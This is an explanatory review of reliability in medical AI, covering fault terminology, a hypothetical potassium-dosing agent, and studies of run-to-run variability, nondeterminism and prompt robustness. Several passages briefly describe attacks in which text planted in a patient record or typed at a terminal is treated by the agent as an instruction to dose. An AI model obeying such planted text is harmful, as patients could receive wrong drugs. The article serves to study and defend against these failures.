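# Reliability of medical AI: predictable performance, fault tolerance and resistance to attack

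## What reliability means for a clinical language system

A clinical language system is a language model used for medical work, together with its developers' instructions, its reference sources, the tools and patient records it can access, and the people who use it. Loosely, the system is reliable if a hospital can count on it. This means that people can predict how well it will perform, that it tolerates faults in its own set-up and in the systems around it, and that it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. Engineers had exact terms for most of these properties long before language models existed. Researchers who test medical AI have borrowed the terms without agreeing on what they mean, so two studies can both report on "robustness" but measure different things.

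### The parts of the system

As a hypothetical example, a hospital ward uses an AI assistant to manage potassium replacement. Blood potassium is usually about 3.5 to 5.0 millimoles per litre, and levels well outside this range can cause dangerous heart rhythms. When the laboratory files a new result, the assistant looks it up, compares it with the hospital's protocol for replacing potassium and, if the value is low, orders a replacement dose.

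This makes it an agent, meaning a language model that takes several steps by itself and acts through tools. Each request it sends to other software is a tool call. The lookup is a tool call that searches the patient record in FHIR, the standard format electronic health records use to exchange data with other software. The order is another tool call. The system also includes a general-purpose model, about a page of instructions (which patients, what threshold, when to stop and call someone), the protocol itself, and a nurse, a pharmacist and a doctor who may or may not look at the order before the drug reaches the patient.

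The model is only one part of a clinical language system. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) assess the deployed system as a whole, and they use an example to show why. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The action is wrong, yet no single part appears to have failed. In a hospital, the superseded document might be last year's potassium protocol. Pan and colleagues conclude that test results hold only for the exact configuration tested, so a hospital that changes the prompt, the model or a tool has to test the affected parts again.

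### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) established the vocabulary that reliability engineers still cite. A failure occurs when the service a user receives departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge the cause to be.

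Suppose the laboratory's server times out when the assistant requests this morning's potassium result. The timeout is the fault. It leads to an error when the connecting software passes on the last value it stored, yesterday's 3.1, as current, and the assistant works from the wrong number. The patient received potassium overnight, and the level is now 4.8. The error becomes a failure when the assistant orders another dose.

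Avizienis and colleagues describe this as a chain that can run through many components. The server's failure to answer is an external fault for the assistant, and the assistant's wrong order is in turn an external fault for the pharmacy system. The chain can also break, and many errors never reach the outside. For example, the pharmacist may query the order, or a fresh result may overwrite the stale one before anybody acts on it.

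Faults can also stay dormant for a long time. Suppose a technician entered the threshold as 5.3 instead of 3.5, which Avizienis and colleagues would class as a configuration fault. The mistake changes nothing for a patient at 3.2, who needs potassium either way. It first matters when a patient arrives with a healthy level of 4.4, which the system would wrongly treat as low.

A system can also meet its specification exactly and still fail. Patients with poor kidney function clear potassium slowly, so an ordinary dose can raise their level too high. If the hospital's dosing rule mentions only the blood potassium value, the assistant can follow the rule and harm one of these patients. Avizienis and colleagues define failure against what the system is for, which the specification may describe wrongly. They accept that some failures therefore take judgement to identify, and that people recognise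 some of them only by the damage. Medicine will often require such judgement, since two competent doctors can disagree about whether a potassium value of 3.4 calls for a dose.

The same paper also distinguishes signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones, and the difference matters on a ward. An assistant that displays "no potassium result available" has failed, but the nurse knows it and can ring the laboratory. In the paper's terms, fault tolerance means avoiding failures while faults are present, by detecting errors and recovering from them. It differs from fault prevention, which tries to keep the server from timing out.

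### Reliability, robustness, resilience and safety

Avizienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings. Both are attributes of dependability, a broader quality that also includes availability and ease of repair.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definitions largely from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness. That document defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given period and in given conditions. NIST also adopts its definition of a safe system, which is one that does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework*,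 a guide from the law firm Metaverse Law, gives the definition of robustness, under which a system maintains "its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" and keeps potential harm to people small in unexpected settings.

Reliability and safety can diverge. An assistant that halts whenever the server is slow provides poor continuity of service, but it will not cause an overdose by relying on an outdated result. Halting can still be unsafe if a patient needs a dose and never receives it. Whether a halt counts as a failure is also open to dispute. Pan and colleagues would count it as reliable behaviour when a system finds its reasoning unsupported and hands over to a human. In older terminology, a system that delivers only part of its service has partially failed, even if its specification allowed for this. A hospital has to choose a definition before it tests anything, because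 the same log will produce different failure rates under each.

Resilience has the least settled meaning of the four words. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, uses it for dependability that persists when things change, and uses robustness for dependability despite external faults. On the ward, a new laboratory coding scheme would test the assistant's resilience, and a server outage would test its robustness. According to Metaverse Law's summary, NIST lists "resilient" together with "secure", which shifts the meaning towards resisting deliberate attack.

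The ISO/IEC definition of reliability also requires a period and a set of conditions, which are hard to specify for a language model. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that the classical engineering definition treats reliability as a probability of working without failure. Applying it therefore requires defining failure, describing the mix of demands the system will meet, and bounding the operating conditions. They argue that nobody can yet do any of this properly for general-purpose agents. An agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, it may encounter any web page or request, and the software around it keeps changing. They therefore offer working measures and don't claim to redefine the term. Pan and colleagues require much the same things, plus documented evidence, before they accept a reliability claim as valid.

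Reliability is easier to define for the potassium assistant than for a general agent. The assistant's job is narrow enough for a hospital to write down what counts as a wrong order, and the ward's past laboratory results describe fairly well the cases it will face. Neither is true of a chatbot that answers whatever patients type.

### Whether attacks belong to reliability

Authors disagree most sharply about deliberate attack. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces MedGuard, a benchmark of 1,000 expert-checked multiple-choice questions for medical language models. MedGuard lists resistance to attack as the only item under "resilience", while its "robustness" category covers colloquial wording, tolerance of errors in the text, and questions in Chinese and Spanish. The test results give this separation some support. Across the eleven models tested, error tolerance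 was among the three strongest areas, with an average score above 0.60, but only GPT-4 scored above 0.60 on the attack questions. These models date from 2024 or earlier and belong to a past generation, but their scores show that a model can cope with typing mistakes and still be vulnerable to attack.

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, instead treat reliability and robustness as separate properties. They define reliability as consistent and dependable output, and robustness as performance that holds up when inputs, data or context shift. Within robustness testing, they distinguish misleading inputs, such as an incomplete or contradictory history, from adversarial inputs, which are designed to exploit a weakness. Of the 33 studies they reviewed, 49 per cent used misleading prompts, 39 per cent used adversarial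 ones, and only 11 studies used scenarios that a clinician could plausibly meet in routine work. Studies were most often marked down for deceptive intent, but such tests can still be fair tests of security, because attacks are not part of routine work.

Rabanser and colleagues use reliability as an umbrella term for consistency (repeated runs give the same result), robustness (performance survives changed conditions), predictability (the agent's stated confidence tracks its success) and safety, by which they mean only that failures have limited severity. They consider natural variation and incidental faults, but not attacks.

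There is a good argument for treating accidents and attacks separately, because past counts are a better guide to accidents. A hospital can log how often its laboratory server times out in a year, and if little changes, the next year will look similar. Multiplying that number by the share of timeouts that end in a wrong dose gives a yearly failure rate. An attacker who plants text in a patient's record, however, chooses wording that works, and tries another if the hospital blocks it. If 2 of 100 known attacks succeed in a test, the hospital cannot treat the risk as 2 per cent, because a competent attacker will use one of those two. Avizienis and colleagues, who want to treat accidents and attacks together, still list a unified measure for the two as future work.

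Their case for treating accidents and attacks together is still strong. They define an attack as a malicious external fault. Like an accident, it usually needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. They compare a break-in to stray radiation getting through where shielding is missing. They also recall that their field once studied only non-malicious faults, then recognized that this addressed only part of the problem. Suppose a tired doctor copies forward a note from last week that reads "continue potassium daily", and the assistant treats it as an instruction. A malicious visitor could type the same words at an unlocked terminal. Both cases exploit the same weakness and lead to the same dose, and checking a fresh potassium value before every order would stop either. Pan and colleagues therefore include expected adversarial conditions in the operating envelope,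 the stated range of conditions that a reliability claim covers.

The boundary between reliability and resistance to attack is also hard to maintain in practice. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks, yet one rule in their safety analysis covers whether the agent gave in to emotional appeals, threats or false claims of authority, and a customer who invents a job title to get a refund is making a small-scale attack.

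The argument from counting is sound about measurement, but it is no reason for a hospital to leave attacks out of its requirements for a system. A requirement for the potassium assistant can cover both ordinary faults and attacks, as long as nobody averages the two results. The result for faults is a rate per thousand orders, and the result for attacks is a record of what an attacker with stated access and effort managed to do. Even the fault rate is less certain than it seems. Pan and colleagues point out that organisations rarely record how much a system was used, and without that figure a rate can't be calculated from a count of failures.

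### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two non-medical benchmarks. GAIA contains general research tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning, and the team used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates a customer-service desk where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

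Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to zero. They had another model rewrite each task in five casual styles, with typos and abbreviations, and they changed the format of dates and field names in the agents' data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model then checked the transcripts for broken rules.

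They also used fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and watching what the system does. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault: a timeout, a server error, a refusal because of too many requests, a lost connection or, in one case out of ten, a truncated, garbled or empty reply.

Two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Results differed considerably across the four dimensions.

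- **Consistency** was weak everywhere. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again under the same conditions. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- **Robustness** divided into two. Most models scored near the ceiling on injected faults and on changed data formats. Rewording the instructions caused much more trouble for some models than for others, especially on GAIA.
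- **Predictability** improved in one respect. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the agent is right, got noticeably better in recent models, with Anthropic's Claude models ahead. Discrimination, which means that right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones, generally improved on τ-bench and stagnated or fell on GAIA.
- **Safety** improved most clearly among the newest and most capable models, which broke far fewer rules. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. The commonest kind was a wrong charge or refund.

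Several of these findings need qualifying before they are applied on a ward. The test behind the strong result on faults was gentler than the figure of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the injector retries each troubled call up to three times, with recovery chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, before the agent receives a fault. All three retries fail about one time in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105), so the agent has to deal with a fault in only about 2 calls in 100. Over a task of ten calls, it has roughly a one-in-five chance of encountering any fault. Nine in ten of those faults are also reported as errors. None of the listed faults returns a complete, well-formed but wrong value, such as yesterday's potassium result returned as today's. Avizienis and colleagues call this kind of gap, where the faults that designers planned for differ from the ones that occur, a lack of fault assumption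 coverage. Rabanser and colleagues say that their disturbances cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use.

Detailed plots of the τ-bench results show that all the agents were severely overconfident, with modest improvement only in newer Claude models. For most models, discarding the low-confidence answers worked no better than discarding answers at random. A ward that planned to send a pharmacist only the cases the assistant marked "unsure" would want much better evidence that its confidence ratings were reliable.

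The wrong refunds are perhaps the most suggestive result for medicine, since a refund, like a dose, is an amount that an agent must get right and then act on. But the study has no medical data to support this analogy. The team ran only one software set-up on each benchmark and used a language model as judge. They also warn that a temperature of zero may make the results look better than they would in practice, because developers who want the highest accuracy may need some randomness. A hospital can borrow the study's method of repeating the runs, disturbing the conditions and reporting the dimensions separately.

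### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability needs no separate measurement if models keep improving. A model that is always right would also be perfectly consistent, and it could state total confidence every time without being overconfident.

They reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and that current models are far from it on realistic agent tasks. Below that level, two systems with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Two potassium assistants, for example, might each get 90 per cent of orders right. One fails on every patient with kidney disease, who make up a tenth of the ward, and handles everybody else correctly, while the other fails on one order in ten with no pattern. The accuracy score does not show which of the two the hospital has bought, yet the hospital can bar the first from kidney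 patients and use it with some confidence for the rest, and has no such fix for the second.

The reply is convincing for now, but how convincing depends on the task. Rabanser and colleagues expect the gap to persist because researchers do keep writing harder benchmarks. A ward's potassium results do not get harder each year, so accuracy on a job this narrow might come close to perfect fairly soon. Even at 99.9 per cent accuracy, a hospital that processes 50,000 potassium results a year would still make 50 wrong decisions, and 50 overdoses would be far worse than 50 slightly late doses.

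Reliability requirements should also rise with autonomy, according to Rabanser and colleagues, because a person who reviews an agent's output can catch its mistakes before they take effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own. The potassium assistant could therefore be useful if it drafts an order for a doctor to sign, but unacceptable if it sends the order straight to the pharmacy.

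## Repeatability across identical runs

A system is repeatable if the same input gives the same result on every run. This is the simplest kind of predictability to test, because the tester reruns the same software with the same patient record and instructions, so any difference in the output is due to the system. Conventional hospital software passes easily, since a rule that orders potassium when a patient's level is below 3.5 will order it every time for a patient at 3.2. A language model given the same record five times may order a dose on four runs and nothing on the fifth.

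### How chance enters the answer

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is.

Suppose the potassium assistant has received a result of 3.4, and the next word will be "order" with a probability of 60 per cent or "withhold" with a probability of 40 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the software picks between the words with these probabilities, and five runs will all produce the same word only about 9 per cent of the time. At 0.5, the probability of "order" rises to about 69 per cent. At zero, the software always picks the more likely word, so every run should produce "order".

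One differently sampled token can change much more than one word, because the model chooses each token based on the text it has already written. The effect spreads further in an agent, because a different first tool call returns different records to reason about.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Answers can still vary at temperature zero because computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits might have to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, does the same again, and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but they add a huge number of values for every token, and the order of addition changes the total slightly.

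A model can give different answers to the same input because the server's workload changes, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines. A server processes requests from different users together in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. When a batch is small, the software may split long sums across several processor cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition and can slightly alter the result. A nurse who submits the same case at 3 a.m. and at 9 a.m. could therefore get different answers, although nobody has changed the system. Many engineers instead blame parallel processing, in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. According to the article, the calculations that produce a model's answer hardly ever depend on this, and a graphics chip that repeats the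 same matrix multiplication a thousand times gives identical results.

Most of these rounding differences don't matter. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, on four models and four kinds of chip. About 90 per cent of the token probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01 per cent, and roughly 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 per cent. The large variations occurred where two or more tokens were serious candidates. When two candidates have equal scores, raising one score by 0.1 moves that token's probability from 50 to 52.5 per cent, but when one already leads by 5 points, the same increase moves its probability only from 99.33 to 99.39 per cent. Larger batches increased the variation, but model size made little difference.

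At temperature zero, rounding can change a word only where the top candidates are nearly tied. The change is harmless if the candidates are synonyms, but not if the choice is between ordering a dose and withholding it. Long answers contain more of these near-ties than short ones.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested repeatability with clinical prompts on two small models. When their machine handled one request at a time, each of the twelve temperature-zero set-ups returned identical text in all 20 runs. When one to three other requests ran alongside, four of the twelve gave more than one version. Fixing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, did not prevent this. Answers to a prompt that asked only for a laboratory value from a note never varied. A prompt about a deteriorating patient produced three versions,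 which all recommended the same action but differed on the type of shock.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, also found that outputs varied at temperature zero, and that they varied more in a model accessed over the internet than in one run locally. This evidence is weaker because the two models were different and Nicholson compared only the wording of responses to non-medical prompts.

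Engineers can remove this variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though this makes the model somewhat slower. A hospital that rents its model from an outside company usually can't make that change itself. Repeatability also doesn't make a system more accurate. If the model scores the wrong medical order slightly higher than the right one, it will now place the wrong one every time.

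### Measures of repeatability

Testers run each task several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. They then need a way to summarise these shares.

The two most common summaries of repeated runs are pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep one that works. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which suits a system where every answer takes effect. If runs of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Testers average these values over all tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses pass^1, the ordinary success rate, and pass^n, the share of tasks that succeeded in all n runs.

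Since p is not known exactly, testers estimate pass^k from c successes in n runs as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulation, gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 8 runs out of 10. Pass@8 is 100 per cent and pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 per cent. This is only an estimate of the chance that eight users in a row are all well served, though the framework's documentation treats it as the chance itself. If the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent, the chance is 0.8^8, or about 17 per cent. The estimate is right on average but very unstable when k is close to n. One more success out of ten would have raised it to 20 per cent, and two more to 100. A dependable pass^8 figure therefore requires far more than ten runs of each task.

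Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as the mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is a task's success rate. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so the measure doesn't reward correctness. The formula comes from dividing the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

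Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of runs on the same task whose results differ, averaged over tasks. It can compare verdicts or the orders themselves. Bellibatlu and colleagues prefer it to counting the tasks that varied at least once, because that count rises with the number of runs. A system that randomly fails one run in ten will show mixed results on 41 per cent of tasks after five runs and 65 per cent after ten, while its pairwise disagreement stays at 0.18.

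The measures distinguish between the two potassium assistants in the earlier example. Both are right 90 per cent of the time, but the first fails on every kidney patient and nobody else, while the second fails one time in ten on any patient.

| Measure | Always fails the same tenth | Fails any case one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@5 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
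| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Pairwise disagreement (right or wrong) | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The second assistant looks almost perfect on pass@5, which would mislead a hospital that lets it place orders unsupervised. The first assistant looks at least as good on the other measures, but its errors all fall on the patients least able to clear an unnecessary dose, and none of these measures accounts for harm.

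The outcome consistency score also depends on the number of runs. With only five runs per task, as in Rabanser and colleagues' study, chance makes a system look steadier than it is. On average, the second assistant would score about 0.71 instead of 0.64, and a system that succeeded half the time at random would score about 0.20 instead of zero. Comparisons between systems tested with the same number of runs are more reliable than the absolute scores.

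### Same patient, different order

All of these measures usually start by judging whether an output is right or wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues wanted to know what such judgments miss when an agent writes orders, so they compared the orders directly.

The team used MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks in which an agent works with a FHIR record server. Five of its ten task families can require the agent to write to the record: recording an observation, making a referral, ordering replacement magnesium, ordering replacement potassium and a follow-up test, or reordering an outdated test. The team took the first ten tasks from each of these families and ran each task five times per model and temperature, using two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. They chose models that a hospital could run on its own hardware when patient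 data can't leave the building, and compressed them to four bits per number to save memory.

Two runs counted as different if the agent sent different content, sent it to a different address on the record server, or sent an order on one run and none on the other. The team calculated these rates only over tasks where the agent ordered something at least once, because the other tasks had no orders to compare.

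| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any order, out of 50 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Set of orders differed | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order missing on some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Sent to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Benchmark's verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Pairwise disagreement between orders | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
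| Average pass rate, all 50 tasks | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

At the higher temperature, Llama's orders varied between identical runs on every task where it placed any. The number of tasks with inconsistent orders rose from 11 to 43, partly because Llama began placing orders on many more tasks. But among the 20 tasks where it placed orders at both temperatures, 10 became inconsistent and none became consistent.

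Some of the differences were technical. The agents sometimes sent an order to the server's general address and sometimes to the specific address for that type of order. When the team sent the same request to both, the server created the order at the specific address and rejected it at the general one. The agents could not have noticed this during the benchmark, because MedAgentBench never carries out orders. It only checks that the request is readable and then replies that the request succeeded.

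Other orders were missing from some runs. On three referral tasks, Qwen made the referral in four runs and produced a badly formed request in the fifth, then repeated the mistake when it retried. In the Llama tasks with missing orders, 72 runs contained no order, and in 61 of those the agent declared that it had finished. Some of these runs may have been right, since the magnesium, potassium and repeat-test tasks sometimes call for no order. The team did not separate correct omissions from missed orders.

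The content changed between runs in 28 of the 43 Llama tasks at the higher temperature. The code for the item differed in 23 tasks, a recorded value in 18, the medication in 5 and the dose in 3, and some tasks differed in more than one way. One task was to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure (the higher number), another entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the lower number), and a third entered 77 under the diastolic code. In a magnesium task, one run ordered a gram of the drug, while another filed an observation and ordered nothing.

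The benchmark's verdict often stayed the same when the agent's orders changed between runs. At temperature 0.7, this happened in 22 of the 43 Llama tasks and all 10 inconsistent Qwen tasks. Across the whole experiment, it happened in 38 tasks. The agent failed all five runs in 36 of them and passed all five in the other two, where only the label beside an identical code changed.

The study shows that weak agents fail in different ways on the same input. It does not show that a good agent succeeds inconsistently, because no task passed on every run while the substance of the order changed. This is a serious limit, since no hospital would install an agent that passes between 18 and 31 per cent of its tasks. The finding still matters to anyone repairing an agent, because a missing order and an order for the wrong drug need different repairs, but both count as the same failure in a pass rate.

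The potassium tasks are the closest real test of the assistant on the imaginary ward, and both models did poorly on them. Qwen never ordered potassium at either temperature, and it passed 46 and 40 per cent of runs, all for patients who needed none. Llama ordered nothing at a temperature of 0.05. At 0.7 it ordered something on seven of the ten tasks, but its orders differed between runs on all seven, and it passed none of its runs on the potassium tasks.

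The rates probably won't carry over to other systems. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested two small models, in one software set-up, on the first tasks of each family rather than a random sample. Tasks within a family behave alike, so 50 tasks provide much less evidence than 50 independent ones would. When the team allowed for this, the uncertainty range for two of the four columns ran from 0 to 100 per cent. A newer version of MedAgentBench gives agents ready-made tools instead of making them write web requests by hand, which would remove many of the technical failures. GPT-4.1 reaches 91 per cent success on that version. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that a leading model might show none of these problems.

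They tested whether the four-bit compression explained the variation by running Qwen with milder, eight-bit compression. All ten tasks that had varied before varied again. The wrong addresses disappeared, but orders now went missing in all ten tasks instead of four, and the clinical content changed in three.

### Repeated medical questions

More researchers have repeated medical questions than medical orders. Questions are easier to compare, especially multiple-choice ones, where the answer is a single letter.

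Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked 14 small models 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, ten times each at three temperatures. Total scores barely moved between repetitions, because answers that changed from wrong to right roughly cancelled those that changed from right to wrong. A stable total therefore does not show that a patient asking one question would get the same answer each time. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a medically trained model, scored 71.7 per cent at a temperature of 0.3 and 70.1 per cent at 0.7, but the share of questions on which it gave the same letter at least nine times out of ten fell from 88 to 60 per cent.

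Larger models may be much more consistent. Pinhanez and colleagues tested three with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At the lowest temperature, these models answered 96 to 99 per cent of questions consistently. But the questions were general rather than medical, and some may have been in the larger models' training data.

The wording of free-text answers nearly always changes between identical runs. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) put 100 consumer health questions to five models, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. Between 76 and 99 per cent of the answers were unique in wording, depending on the model and the question set. The meaning seemed to hardly change. The ten answers to each question averaged 0.94 to 0.97 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical. One model described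 afibrinogenaemia, a rare bleeding disorder, in ten different wordings with nearly the same content.

This is reassuring about style, but less so about doses. Buskila warns that the similarity measure has a high floor. It gave every model about 0.85 when it compared the answers with the reference answers, even though a separate AI judge's average marks for correctness ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. A score of 0.95 could therefore hide a real difference. Two paragraphs of advice can be almost identical as text even if one recommends 20 millimoles of potassium and the other 40. The measure is probably good enough for a leaflet on bleeding disorders, but when an answer contains a number a patient will act on, testers should extract the number and compare it directly.

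### Consistent errors and equivalent orders

A system that makes the same error on every run is perfectly repeatable. If the potassium threshold is mistyped as 5.3, for example, the assistant will order a dose for a healthy patient on every run, so outcome consistency will be 1 and pairwise disagreement will be zero. Pass^k would show the fault only if the test includes healthy patients.

Such errors are common among language models. BioMistral-7B, one of the medical models in Pinhanez and colleagues' test, answered about three quarters of the exam questions consistently at the lowest temperature, and was wrong on about two thirds of those. Among the larger models on general questions, nearly all the errors were consistent. Llama-3.3-70B was consistently wrong on 18 per cent of questions and inconsistently wrong on only 1 per cent. Running a model several times can expose inconsistent errors,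 because the answers disagree, but not consistent ones, and taking the majority answer would correct neither. Better models may therefore make fewer errors that repetition can reveal, and a hospital that relies on repeated runs to catch mistakes will miss most of the remaining errors.

Two runs can also differ in wording but mean the same thing. An order for 20 millimoles of potassium chloride and an order for 1.5 grams are practically the same dose, but a computer that compares the text will report a disagreement. Conversely, a small difference in wording can be dangerous, as when one order reads "by mouth" and an otherwise identical one reads "into a vein".

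Bellibatlu and colleagues faced this problem with referrals when two runs used the same procedure code but labelled it differently, as "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral". The team ignored labels when comparing clinical content. If they had counted them, the number of tasks where Llama's content changed at the lower temperature would have risen from 0 to 10 out of 21. Their rule can still count a change where a doctor would see none, because it always treats different codes as different orders.

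Any rule for deciding whether two outputs match requires a judgment about which differences matter. A hospital's pharmacists could make that judgment. They would count differences in the drug, the dose after conversion to one unit, the route, the timing and the patient, but not in spelling. They need to decide before the test, because a supplier who sees the results first can choose whichever rule makes the system look more consistent.

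## Stability when the wording of a case changes

Medical advice is stable under rewording if it stays the same when the wording of a case changes but the clinical facts do not. To test this, the tester rewords the input and checks whether the system reaches the same decision, whereas a repeatability test uses the same input each time. Researchers often call this property prompt robustness, since a prompt is the text a model receives.

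Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) define stable advice formally in *The Medium is the Message*. Let d be a patient's message and d′ the same message after a harmless change. The model f turns a message into a reply, and a second function g extracts the decision from the reply, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The advice is stable if g(f(d)) = g(f(d′)), which means that both replies contain the same decision, even if they phrase it differently.

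### Four kinds of harmless change

The potassium assistant gets the patient's potassium level from the laboratory, but suppose it also reads the nursing notes to check whether the patient has kidney disease and can swallow tablets. The note "Kidney function normal, swallows tablets well" can change in four ways without altering either fact.

| Kind of change | The note after the change |
|---|---|
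| Rephrasing | "No renal impairment. Manages oral medication without difficulty." |
| Typing or transcription noise | "Kidny function normal, swalows tablets wel" |
| Irrelevant personal or stylistic detail | "Lovely retired teacher! Kidney function normal, swallows tablets really well" |
| Change of language | "Función renal normal, traga bien los comprimidos" |

Each kind of wording change is harmless only up to a limit. Dictation software that confuses hypokalaemia (low potassium) with hyperkalaemia (high potassium) changes a clinical fact. Noise is harmless only while a competent reader can still work out what the writer meant. Planting a false statement in a case is a different test because it changes the facts.

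### Accuracy ratio and flip rate

The accuracy ratio is the accuracy after a change divided by the accuracy before it. A ratio of 1 means that overall accuracy stayed the same, and a ratio of 0.9 means that the number of correct answers fell by a tenth. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changed, whether or not the original decision was correct.

Suppose the potassium assistant decides between "dose" and "no dose" for 100 patients, and a tester then rewords all their notes.

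| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 10 |

The assistant gets 80 of the 100 decisions right both before and after the rewording, so the accuracy ratio is exactly 1. Yet the rewording changed the decision for 20 patients, and for ten of them the new decision was wrong. When accuracy stays at 80 per cent, the flip rate can be anywhere from zero to 40 per cent. When it stays at 60 per cent, the flip rate can reach 80 per cent.

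The flip rate also needs a baseline, because results can differ between two runs on identical notes. The assistant that fails one order in ten at random will give different results on about 18 per cent of orders when the same notes are run twice. If its flip rate after rewording is also 18 per cent, the rewording has had no visible effect. A tester should therefore run the original notes twice and compare that flip rate with the one after rewording.

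A system can also score a perfect zero by ignoring the notes, since an assistant that orders potassium for everybody never changes its decision. The test set therefore needs some pairs in which a fact changes and the decision should change with it, for example when a potassium level of 3.2 becomes 4.2.

### Typing errors, sound-alike words and missing words

Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested three kinds of damage to a text: typing errors, homophones (words that sound alike, such as "disease" and "decease") and deleted words. Each was applied at three levels, the heaviest of which affected half of the characters for typing errors, 30 per cent of the words for homophones and half of the words for deletions. A GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older model trained on biomedical text, classified tweets by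 emotion and medical abstracts by type of disease. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes.

The score changed by less than 5 per cent in 151 of 270 comparisons with the undamaged text (56 per cent). It fell by between 5 and 50 per cent in 104 comparisons and by more than half in 15.

The total of 270 counts several scores for the same run, such as accuracy and precision, as separate comparisons. Joshi also gives a breakdown by type of damage that counts each combination of model, task, damage and level once.

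| Damage | Score rose | Fell under 5% | Fell 5–50% | Fell over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

All the collapses came from deleting words, which can change the meaning of a case. If a note loses the words "kidney disease", the assistant should be expected to decide differently. Without the deletions, the score held up in 32 of 48 combinations, even though some of those texts had errors in half of their characters. The results also varied by task, and 12 of the 15 collapses in the larger count came from the tweets. On the questions about medical notes, the closest of the three tasks to hospital work, the score rose or stayed level in 47 of 54 comparisons and never collapsed.

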